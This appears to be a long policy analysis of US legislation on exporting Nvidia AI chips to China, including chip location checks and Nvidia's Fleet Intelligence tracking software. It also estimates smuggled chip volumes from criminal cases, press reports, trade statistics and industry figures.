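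Location checks also can't show who is using a chip. If a Chinese developer rented a server in Malaysia, the check would still find the server where it should be. A skilled adversary might also fake a chip's location, for example by extracting its secret key and putting it in a device near the landmark server.

A missing response is harder to interpret than a delayed one, because someone who takes a server to China can disconnect it from the landmark servers, leaving no delay to measure. The check still helps if the exporter has to explain every chip that stops answering. Huizenga's amendment would let Commerce require a report whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. Such a rule would have helped against the scheme alleged in the DeepSeek case, because a landmark server could have kept testing the chips every hour after the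 inspectors left.

### Backdoors and Fleet Intelligence

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a company blog post that Nvidia's chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should not have any. A backdoor is a hidden way for someone other than the owner to get into a device, and a kill switch lets an outsider turn it off. Reber compared building in a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it had sold. He argued that hackers and hostile governments would find and use such features.

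Nvidia was answering Beijing as well as Congress. China's internet regulator had summoned the company days earlier over the H20 and mentioned the American proposals to track chips. Nvidia would have found it hard to reassure Chinese customers while supporting a law that would add location checks to its products.

Reber's warning doesn't describe signal-delay checks very well. Answering a timing query reveals a chip's rough position, but it doesn't let anyone read the owner's data or turn the chip off. The warning fits another part of Cotton's bill better, under which Commerce would have to study further mechanisms and could later make them compulsory. These included ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which would presumably cover disabling them.

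Some people in AI policy had openly proposed this. *英伟达听证会背后，Anthropic派系的五年围猎* (Sleepy, 2026), a commentary hostile to Anthropic, cites a 2023 article by Luke Muehlhauser, then on Anthropic's board. Muehlhauser suggested building features into advanced chips that could verify compliance with export controls and perhaps allow remote shutdown in an emergency. So Nvidia had some reason to think that location checks might be a first step. Cotton also acknowledged the security risk in his bill, which required Commerce to examine whether the mechanisms would create new vulnerabilities.

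Huizenga's amendment met most of these objections. It does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a "geofence" that stops a chip from working outside a set area, or physical changes to the hardware. Commerce might still try to impose these under its other powers.

Nvidia introduced its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, says the service is free and that Nvidia promoted it in May 2026 as a way for customers to see all their chips, monitor their health and verify their integrity. The software estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) notes that it is not a GPS device or a remote off switch.

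Reber had left room for such a product in the same 2025 post, where he wrote that optional software under the user's control, such as a phone's "find my phone" feature, was not a backdoor. But Fleet Intelligence soon became less optional. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud companies in the region had to join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified in the Senate, Nvidia said it would require all "neoclouds" (specialist companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software.

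Nvidia's programme and the Chip Security Act now differ mainly in who controls them. Nvidia chooses which customers to include and how to respond when one fails a check, and it can change those decisions. Under the bill, Commerce would set the requirements for Nvidia, AMD and other exporters, and breaking them would violate export-control law. Nvidia's customers use Fleet Intelligence to verify their chips for BIS audits, while the bill would let BIS keep its own register.

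According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia also gave no start date, no list of chips and no penalty for customers that refuse. Fleet Intelligence relies on cryptographic self-reporting, which works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. That excludes the H100 and H200, the chips involved in the $160 million smuggling case.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a small fraction of the chips in use. At roughly $65,000 each, based on the American list price of an eight-chip B300 server, 100,000 chips would be worth about $6.5 billion. Nvidia sold about $109 billion of data-centre products in the quarter to October 2026 alone. The new requirement should increase the software's coverage.

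Customers may accept tracking more readily if it helps them get chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helped his customers get approval. Cotton's bill proposed the same bargain in 2025, although only the government can grant the approvals.

### The GAIN AI Act

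The GAIN AI Act would have made Nvidia and other chipmakers serve American customers first, but it would not have banned sales to China outright. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, promoted it as "simply an American first amendment to the NDAA", according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025).

The proposal appeared in the Senate's defence bill in early September 2025. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* describes an early version that put American buyers ahead of buyers in allied countries as well as China. By the time the Senate voted, the proposal applied only to sales to about two dozen "countries of concern".

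Banks introduced it again as a separate bill on 6 November, with Elizabeth Warren, Tom Cotton, Chuck Schumer, Dave McCormick and Chris Coons. Under this text, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a company applying to sell AI chips to a Chinese buyer would have to certify that:

- it had advertised the chips to American buyers for at least 15 business days and given preference to any who asked for them and took real steps to buy within another 15;
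- it had no backlog of American orders for the same chip, or for a comparable one that used much the same production or supply;
- it could not reasonably foresee such a backlog, or a loss of production capacity for American customers, in the next 12 months;
- it was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms than Americans.

BIS would have to refuse any application without the certificate. The bill would also let large American cloud companies that BIS designated as "trusted" send chips to their own data centres in places such as the United Arab Emirates without a licence, as long as they kept most of their computing power in the United States. This may help explain why Microsoft, and reportedly Amazon's cloud division, supported the bill.

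Nvidia said the GAIN AI Act addressed a problem that did not exist, because the company never deprived American customers in order to serve other countries. Huang later called the bill more harmful than the AI Diffusion Rule. David Sacks, the White House adviser, urged Republican senators to drop it, and the administration thought it would undermine the plan to spread American chips around the world, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*.

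Some critics were outside the chip industry. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argued that the certificate would damage the global market for American chips. Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025) called the bill a government-imposed price control. That is an exaggeration, since Nvidia could still set its own prices as long as Chinese buyers did not get a better deal. But the bill would have let the government decide which customers a private company served first.

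Warren replied that American start-ups and small businesses should not have to wait in line behind Chinese technology giants. In *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, MacKenzie, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, pointed to the B30A, a Blackwell chip, more powerful than the H100, that Nvidia was developing for China.

The Senate passed its defence bill, including the GAIN provisions, on 9 October 2025. The vote was 77 to 20, according to MeriTalk, but it was on the whole bill, and the GAIN text was in a package of supposedly uncontroversial amendments. The House version did not include the proposal, which made it easier for negotiators to remove when they combined the two bills. They dropped it in early December, which Sleepy attributes to opposition from Nvidia and the White House. Trump announced the H200 sales days later, on 8 December.

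### Whether American customers were waiting

Nvidia's claim that it was not keeping Americans waiting holds up reasonably well for chips it had already made. In a post on X in early September 2025, the company said it had enough H100s and H200s to fill every order without delay, and that H20 sales did not reduce its supply of other chips. It had just written off billions of dollars' worth of H20s and related commitments, and few customers outside China wanted them. Reports that AI chips had "sold out" were partly about cloud companies that had rented out every chip they owned, which doesn't mean Nvidia couldn't supply more.

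The claim is much weaker for chips that Nvidia had yet to make. On its November 2025 earnings call, Nvidia said that memory and manufacturing capacity were among the constraints on its growth. Huang had said the previous month that the company could foresee about $500 billion of business for Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, through 2026. The H200 uses the same type of memory as Blackwell and similar advanced packaging, so making more of one can reduce the supply of the other. The B30A would have competed with American orders even more directly.

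A full order book would not necessarily have blocked sales under the GAIN AI Act, though. An order would have counted towards the backlog only if the customer had documented it and Nvidia could not fill it within the industry's normal delivery times. If a year's wait was normal, an order that took eleven months to fill would not have counted.

The amount at stake also depends on how much China buys. Nvidia's licensed sales there in the quarter to October 2026 were $2.4 billion, or 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. If revenue is a rough guide to factory capacity, cancelling those sales would have given everyone else about 2 per cent more chips, which few American customers would have noticed. Sales of $12.5 billion a quarter, the rate implied by Huang's $50 billion estimate, would have been about 11 per cent of that revenue. At that level, a start-up with little bargaining power might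 well have waited longer for its chips.

If Nvidia was right that nobody was waiting, the bill should have done it little harm, because it could have signed the certificate and shipped the chips. But it had reason to worry about signing, because the certificate covered a year of future supply, the category of "comparable" chips was broad, and BIS was to set penalties for misrepresentation. The bill also named statements to investors as evidence of what a company could foresee, and Nvidia was telling investors that demand was enormous while telling senators that American customers had all the chips they needed. Both statements could be true, but the first would make a lawyer hesitate to certify the second.

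BIS adopted a similar test anyway in its January 2026 rule on the H200. Nvidia later obtained licences on those terms, so it was evidently possible to make such a promise. The company reiterated its support for "first and best access" to leading chips for American and allied customers in its statement of 30 November 2026. Banks pressed Huang on the apparent reversal at the Senate hearing three days later, asking, "and now you're saying you're for it?"

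### The SAFE Chips and AI OVERWATCH Acts

Senators Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the SAFE Chips Act on 4 December 2025. It would have kept the existing limits on chip exports to China in place for 30 months. Trump approved H200 sales four days later, the kind of change the bill was meant to prevent.

Nvidia's argument about Huawei is especially strong against a freeze. If Chinese chips improve while the limit stays fixed, American products that were competitive at the start will become unsaleable. In its November 2026 statement, Nvidia asked for limits that would adapt "as technology advances". Supporters of a freeze want a fixed limit because it becomes stricter as American chips improve. But freezing existing limits is much less useful once an administration has loosened them, and Congress turned to a different bill.

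Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 18 December 2025, ten days after the H200 decision. According to Sleepy, the bill would require BIS to refuse all applications to sell Blackwell-class chips to countries of concern. For other advanced chips, Congress would have 30 days to block a licence by joint resolution. Mast's committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026. In February, Warren and Banks announced a Senate version, which Warren described as a reworking of the GAIN AI Act.

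The version negotiators had agreed on by December 2026 would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). It keeps the 30-day review and adds a provision, backed by McCormick, against Chinese companies using advanced chips in overseas data centres. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the ban would last until at least the middle of 2028. Nvidia would lose no current sales, because the administration was already refusing to license Blackwell, but no president could change the policy during that time without going back to Congress.

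The review of other licences would give Congress little power to block them. A joint resolution needs the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, and the president's own Commerce Department would have supported the licence. Congress has a similar power over large arms sales and has never stopped one with it. The 30-day review would still require the administration to disclose sales before they happened, and some buyers or sellers might prefer to avoid the attention.

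### Rented chips and chipmaking machines

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control access to chips over a network as well as shipments of the chips. The House passed it in January 2026. On 4 December, Nanos and colleagues still listed it among the legislation to come. BIS had already restricted some rentals in November, but lawyers disagreed about how far its existing powers reached. A law would make such rules harder to challenge in court. Nvidia now supports such a law, and in its 30 November statement it asked Congress to give the new remote-access rules a basis in statute.

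The MATCH Act, short for the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, targets companies that make chipmaking machines. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, offered a substitute text of the bill in April 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026). According to Faisal, the bill would restrict equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators softened a ban on servicing restricted machines in China, so companies could still service them with American permission.

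ASML has more to lose from the MATCH Act than Nvidia, since ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Nvidia might even benefit, because the act, if it worked, would hold back Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. But that would also weaken Nvidia's argument that Huawei will take the sales Nvidia loses.

### The fight over the 2027 defence bill

In mid-July 2026, American news outlets reported that the Senate would put the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts into its defence bill for fiscal 2027. The Chinese embassy in Washington complained of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate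 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

Nvidia and AMD tried to repeat the success of 2025 by going through the White House. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) cites a Politico report of 29 September that both companies had been contacting the White House and senior Commerce officials more often in the preceding weeks. They wanted the administration to persuade lawmakers to remove or soften the China provisions, including the AI OVERWATCH Act and proposed changes to the Chip Security Act.

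Both companies repeated Nvidia's argument that broad restrictions help Chinese chipmakers. The argument was stronger against the review of licences than against the Blackwell ban, since neither company was allowed to sell its best chips to China anyway. AMD had a particular interest in the review because its MI325X, like the H200, had become eligible for case-by-case licensing in January.

The lobbying looked worse because Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had attended a state dinner for Xi Jinping a week before the Politico report. Warren had written to Trump on 22 September asking him to confirm that Huang would not be at the negotiating table during Xi's visit.

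By the end of November, Nvidia was in a much weaker position. Huang had resigned and returned, the company had stopped its licensed sales to China, and BIS had tightened its rules. On 30 November Nvidia said it trusted Congress, working with the administration, to decide which chips companies could sell to countries of concern and in what quantities. The statement was hard to reconcile with Nvidia's request, two months earlier, that the White House have the three bills removed, though it did not endorse them.

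Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His committee handles export controls, and Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. Scott gave his approval shortly before opening the hearing at which Huang acknowledged smuggling.

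The combined bill had not appeared by 4 December, though Bloomberg expected it within days. Both chambers still had to pass it, and negotiators could change the details. But the measures were in a stronger position than the GAIN AI Act had been a year earlier, because leaders in both the House and the Senate had agreed to include them. If the final text included them, Trump could stop them only by vetoing the whole defence bill. He vetoed a defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

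## How many restricted chips reached China

Based on public evidence, anywhere from about 15,000 to about a million restricted Nvidia chips could have reached China by late 2026. The low figure is the total from American criminal cases, which cover only the smugglers prosecutors have found. The high figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm that relies partly on unpublished data. Nvidia could fairly call smuggling marginal if the total were near 15,000, but a million smuggled chips would provide more computing power than Huawei was expected to produce in all of 2026.

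### Cases with guilty pleas

Guilty pleas are the strongest evidence, because the defendants admitted the crime in court. In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. That is about 6,800 chips at $23,500 each, the H100 price implied by Anthropic's figures.

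Fewer chips than that probably reached China, because the $160 million includes attempted exports, some chips went to other destinations, and the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash during the wider investigation. The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026. Prosecutors also charged two other businessmen, one of whom ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company, but Hsu's plea does not prove the charges against them.

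The Florida case of November 2025 is much smaller. Prosecutors charged four people with sending chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, using a Tampa front company that called itself a realtor but never handled any property. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) reports that 400 A100s, the generation before the H100, got through. That is enough for about 50 servers. Law enforcement stopped two later shipments. One contained ten supercomputers with H100s, and the other contained 50 H200s.

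A Tampa man who had used the sham property company pleaded guilty to export violations on 8 December 2026, according to *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* (Axelbank, 2026). The authorities could stop the last two shipments because they had already found the group, so the case does not show that they intercept half of all shipments.

### Charges without a verdict

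Two other cases would add substantially to the total if prosecutors prove them. In August 2025 the Justice Department announced the arrest of two Chinese nationals accused of exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips between October 2022 and July 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Extended Prison Time Possible for Illegal Exports to China* (2025). In October 2026 the authorities arrested Greg Lui, who ran a small company called Earthmade Computer, over the alleged smuggling of $300 million worth of servers. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million worth of computer* (2026) dates the alleged shipments to 2023 and 2024, about two years before anyone was arrested for them.

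Another case helps Nvidia's side. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with trying to buy servers for China in the name of Thai companies. One of them had ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, and 600 of the servers contained controlled chips. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle Artificial* says the server company noticed that someone copied into an email ran a business based in China. The chip designer then couldn't verify the Thai end user, and the sale was never completed. A second attempt, for 500 servers, also failed.

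Prosecutors identify the chip designer only as a California company, which describes both Nvidia and AMD. Either way, a supplier two steps from the final user checked the buyer and stopped a large diversion, much as Huang said the industry did.

### Two figures in the Supermicro case

In the largest case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people linked to Supermicro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that they had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use, then sent the servers on to buyers in China.

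News reports often describe this as the smuggling of $2.5 billion worth of servers. Freifeld (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, for example, writes that the three stood accused of conspiring to divert about that much. But the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* uses two figures for two different things:

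- About $2.5 billion is the value of all the servers that the Southeast Asian company bought from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025.
- At least $510 million is the value of the American-assembled servers that the defendants allegedly diverted to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

The first figure is the most that could have reached China by this one route, since the company could not have diverted more Supermicro servers than it bought. The second is a minimum and covers only a few weeks. Some of the remaining $2 billion worth of servers may also have gone to China, and some may have stayed in Southeast Asia.

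In the same press release, an FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers", which roughly fits $510 million if each cost a little over half a million dollars, but is far too few for $2.5 billion. But prosecutors also allege that the defendants showed auditors thousands of non-working replicas in place of servers that had already left for China. If each replica stood for one missing server, even 2,000 servers at $300,000 each would come to $600 million. So the true figure is probably above $510 million, but nobody has shown that it is close to $2.5 billion.

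The servers contained H100, H200 and Blackwell-generation B200 chips, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. An H100 server costs about $35,000 per chip, and a Blackwell server about $65,000. At those prices, $510 million would buy 8,000 to 15,000 chips, and $2.5 billion would buy 38,000 to 71,000.

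Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. His plea makes it hard to argue that there was no conspiracy, but it does not establish how many servers went to China or whether the other defendants took part. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin in March 2027.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth person to the case, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company. They allege that Shao paid for Nvidia servers for the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed and its customers, and arranged for the servers to be shipped to China. Oreskovic (2026) writes in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* that this appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling. The prosecutor in charge said that some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military. If that is true,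 Huang was wrong to assume that buyers with such ties would avoid American chips.

The new charges may not raise the total. International Business Times' *Smuggling of Nvidia Chips by Megaspeed Puts U.S. Export Controls Under New* (2026) still puts the case at about $2.5 billion. It adds that prosecutors have charged neither Megaspeed nor Nvidia, and that officials say Nvidia has cooperated. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an article produced with AI tools, mentions an alleged order for more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf. The Thai case shows that servers can be ordered without being delivered, so these do not belong in a count of what reached China.

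### Supermicro's inquiry and the arrests in Taiwan

After the March charges, Supermicro's independent directors investigated the company with help from an outside law firm and forensic accountants. In August 2026 they said they had found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the alleged scheme. They examined the transactions in the indictment and "a selection of other customers who bought restricted products", according to *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026).

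These findings are weak evidence of how many servers went to China. Liaw had left by then, so he was not a "current" manager. The directors also found no evidence that Supermicro had sold controlled products to banned buyers, but diversion involves selling to a permitted buyer, so this finding does not rule out the alleged scheme. According to Circuit, a security-industry publication, the review found employees who had failed to apply the export rules properly. Supermicro dismissed some of them, all from sales, technical support or business development, but did not say how many.

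In 2024, an earlier internal inquiry looked at 11 of the company's export transactions and found no sign that anyone had tried to evade the controls. Gerut points out that the alleged smuggling was under way at the time, according to the prosecutors' dates. Such a small sample can easily miss a scheme that runs through one customer, especially if the customer's paperwork is false.

Federal prosecutors sent Supermicro a grand jury subpoena in June 2026, and in July the Taiwanese authorities detained four of its employees for questioning. On 24 July, as part of the same investigation, Taiwanese investigators searched the home and workplace of an Nvidia employee and detained him on suspicion of falsifying business documents. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal* notes that the authorities did not accuse Nvidia itself. Even if the employee did falsify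 documents, that would not show that the company took part.

The Taiwanese cases may not help much in estimating volume either. Selling Nvidia chips to China was not in itself a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors relied on laws against fraud and false paperwork. They can win such a case without proving how many chips reached China.

Nvidia answered that "even relatively small exporters and shipments are subject to thorough review". The failed Thai orders support this, but the Supermicro case counts against it. If the charges are right, shipments worth half a billion dollars got past the manufacturer's auditors in a few weeks.

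### Adding up the criminal cases

| Case | Value | What the value covers | Latest reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two arrests, August 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars | Alleged exports, 2022–25 | Charged |
| Florida, November 2025 | About $4 million | 400 A100s allegedly delivered; later shipments stopped | One man pleaded guilty |
| Hao Global, December 2025 | At least $160 million | Exports and attempted exports | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty; two others charged |
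| Supermicro, March and December 2026 | $510 million to $2.5 billion | Alleged diversion in a few weeks; all purchases by one company | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw awaits trial |
| Thai orders, March 2026 | $170 million | An order that failed | Three people charged |
| Earthmade Computer, October 2026 | $300 million | Alleged exports, 2023–24 | Lui arrested |

Without the Thai order, these cases total between $1 billion and $3 billion, most of it still only alleged. That is about 15,000 chips at the low end if all of them were Blackwell chips, or about 86,000 at the high end if all of them were H100s.

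This total includes some failed attempts, so it could overstate what the charged groups delivered. But it almost certainly understates the whole trade, because investigators need a tip or a mistake by the smugglers to start a case, and then need documents and suspects within reach of an American court. A careful broker in Malaysia who never visits the United States may not appear in the table.

### What reporters found

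In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in about three months, after Washington tightened its rules that spring. It based the figure on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade. The Supermicro charges, filed eight months later, make the figure more believable. If prosecutors are right, one route carried $510 million worth in a few weeks of that period.

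The Financial Times's figure of $1 billion and the Justice Department's figure of half a billion dollars can't be added together, because the first may include the Supermicro servers counted in the second. The Justice Department's allegation is better read as a check on the newspaper's figure.

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that the American government suspected smugglers of moving Nvidia chips through Thailand to Alibaba, one of China's largest AI and cloud companies. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Warren named the alleged go-between as OBON, a Thai company. This is a suspicion rather than a charge, and the letter gives no quantity. Nvidia's argument about service and support is less persuasive for Alibaba than for a small reseller, because Alibaba has thousands of its own engineers and the scale to keep spare machines.

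Warren's letter also cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that a Chinese AI firm had disclosed $92 million worth of servers with banned Nvidia chips. The amount is small, about 1,400 Blackwell chips or 2,600 H100s, but the evidence is unusually good because a company has little reason to invent a purchase that could bring American sanctions.

In November 2026 CBS News examined a route that starts in the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that some American companies with Chinese owners had obtained advanced Nvidia chips and then leased or sold them to firms in Southeast Asia. This does not prove that the chips went on to China, and some of the leasing may have been lawful. Still, a search limited to Nvidia's Asian customers could miss a large part of the trade.

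The Shenzhen repair firms that Reuters visited offer a rough independent check. One firm handled up to 500 chips a month. If one chip in ten needed repair each year, which is a guess, its customers would have owned about 60,000. Many of the chips may have been A100s that China bought lawfully before October 2022. Still, the firms found enough work to stay open, which is hard to explain if China had only a few thousand banned chips.

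### Estimates of the whole trade

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. Its middle figure was 140,000. The range is wide because the researchers relied heavily on press reports and had to judge how much smuggling those reports had missed. The estimate covers only 2024, before Blackwell servers were available in large numbers.

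SemiAnalysis compares the number of chips that leave the factories with the number it can find in data centres outside China, and treats much of the shortfall as chips that went to China. On this basis, Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity ended up there. The comparison depends on finding nearly every data centre elsewhere. Chips in warehouses, unfinished buildings or small private installations would look like smuggled ones.

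They support the claim with public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much Taiwanese server equipment, by value, as Taiwan reports sending it. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sent them, so a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China appears only in the Chinese figures. The discrepancy shows that many Taiwanese servers reach China through other countries, but not whether those servers contain restricted chips, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

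The best clue to what the servers contained is their price. Servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average declared value of $350,000 to $450,000, and the average rose steeply in 2026. An ordinary server costs a small fraction of that, so a large share must have been AI servers. SemiAnalysis estimates the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. Licensed H200 chips can't easily explain this trade, because the January 2026 rule requires them to pass through the United States and Nvidia's licensed sales by October came to less than $3.3 billion.

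Customs data can be wrong, though Nanos and colleagues call these public sources "infallible". Importers can declare the wrong value or category, and some of the expensive machines might contain other companies' chips. But other researchers can check the statistics, which makes them better evidence than rumour. The statistics also leave out what SemiAnalysis believes is the largest source of smuggled chips, re-export from the United States, which is the route CBS News was investigating.

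In May 2026, Culper Research made a similar-sounding claim about a different measure. It alleged that China still drove more than 20 per cent of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal 2026, through illegal diversion and through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Culper is a short seller, which bets on companies' shares falling, so it stood to make money if investors believed the report. This is a reason to check its evidence more carefully, though short sellers have also exposed real frauds.

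If computing products made up about three-quarters of Nvidia's $215.9 billion revenue that year, a fifth of that computing revenue would be roughly $32 billion. Nvidia attributed $19.7 billion of revenue from all its products to customers headquartered in China. For Culper's figure to be right, at least another $13 billion of Chinese demand must have been recorded under companies based elsewhere. That is possible with little or no smuggling. If a Malaysian data centre bought Blackwell chips to rent to a Chinese developer, the sale would count as revenue "driven by China", and such arrangements were mostly lawful in fiscal 2026. The 20 per cent figure is therefore an estimate of Nvidia's dependence on China, and a poor guide to how many restricted chips crossed the border.

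### Converting 1.5 gigawatts into chips

A gigawatt is a million kilowatts. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, or 1.3 per chip, and one with eight B200s about 14 kilowatts, or 1.8 per chip. Networking and cooling add perhaps a tenth. The calculation is then:

- If all the chips were H100s or H200s, at 1.4 kilowatts each, 1.5 gigawatts is about 1,070,000 chips.
- If all of them were B200s, at 2 kilowatts each, it is 750,000 chips.

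The real mix would fall somewhere in between. This assumes that SemiAnalysis counted the power of the whole installation, as the industry usually does. If it counted only the chips' own power, 700 to 1,000 watts each, the total would be 1.5 to 2.1 million chips.

At $35,000 for an H100 and $65,000 for a B200, these chips would have cost $37 billion to $49 billion before any smuggler's markup. Nvidia sold enough chips for that to be possible. Its total revenue from February 2024 to October 2026 was about $640 billion, so the estimate would mean that 6 to 8 per cent of its sales ended up in China illegally.

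The public trade data supports only part of the total. At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, $11 billion buys 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips. If these were all B200s, they would use 0.44 gigawatts, less than a third of the total. The rest would have to come from earlier years, from routes the statistics miss or from SemiAnalysis's private data.

Chips of different generations can't be compared one for one, so the last column of the next table gives the quantities in Blackwell equivalents, based on total processing performance. An H100 or H200 counts as 0.44 of a Blackwell chip.

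| Source of chips | Number of chips | Equivalent in Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal cases, all years | 15,000–86,000 | 15,000–38,000 |
| Center for a New American Security, middle estimate for 2024 | 140,000 | 61,000 |
| Trade data for 2026, if all are AI servers | 220,000 | Up to 220,000 |
| SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts, all years | 750,000–1,070,000 | 470,000–750,000 |
| Licensed H200 sales, to October 2026 | Up to 110,000 | Up to 48,000 |
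| Huawei's expected output in 2026 | – | About 240,000 |

The licensed figure is based on an assumed price of $30,000 per H200. The Huawei figure is the roughest. It combines an estimate, cited by Anthropic, that Huawei would reach 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing capacity in 2026 with the assumption that Nvidia would sell the equivalent of about six million Blackwell chips that year.

If SemiAnalysis is right, smugglers brought in at least ten times as much computing power as Nvidia sold under licence in 2026, and two or three times what Huawei was expected to make that year. The comparison with Huawei is a little unfair because the smuggled chips accumulated over several years. Even so, smuggling on that scale would have undone much of what the controls were meant to achieve. The number of smuggled chips would also approach the "millions of chips" that Amodei thought smugglers could never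 supply, though they would be spread among many owners and nobody could use them all for one training run.

Smuggling probably went well beyond the criminal cases, given the trade data and the limits on what prosecutors can find. If those cases covered nearly all of it, smuggling would have added less to China's supply than licensed sales did, and the dispute over it would matter little.

Adding up estimates for the separate years gives a middle figure. The think tank's estimate for 2024 is 140,000 chips. The Financial Times's figure of $1 billion in three months would come to $4 billion, or about 60,000 Blackwell chips, if that rate held for all of 2025. The trade data is consistent with up to 220,000 chips for 2026. The total is about 420,000 chips, equivalent to some 340,000 Blackwell chips. Each estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and the one for 2025 is probably low because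 the newspaper reported a minimum. But a few hundred thousand chips fits more of the evidence than either end of the range.

That many chips would be about 3 per cent of Nvidia's sales over the period, but more than Huawei was expected to make in 2026. Nvidia could honestly regard the trade as small relative to its business, even though it would be one of China's main sources of compute.

### What would narrow the range

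Liaw's trial could settle how much of the $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China, if prosecutors introduce shipping records for the whole period. That would raise the minimum estimate by up to $2 billion, but it would reveal little about chips that reached China by other routes.

SemiAnalysis could narrow the top of the range by publishing the years its 1.5-gigawatt figure covers, the mix of chips, and the list of data centres it subtracted. Other researchers could then look for sites it had missed. Every 100 megawatts of overlooked Blackwell chips, in Indonesia or the Gulf for example, would lower the estimate by 50,000 chips.

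Random physical checks would give a better estimate than either. BIS could choose data centres in Southeast Asia at random, match the serial numbers on their chips against sales records, and calculate the share that is missing. Inspectors usually go where they already suspect something, so their findings can't be generalised to other data centres. They would also need to confirm that the machines work, since the Supermicro defendants allegedly used replicas to get past an audit.

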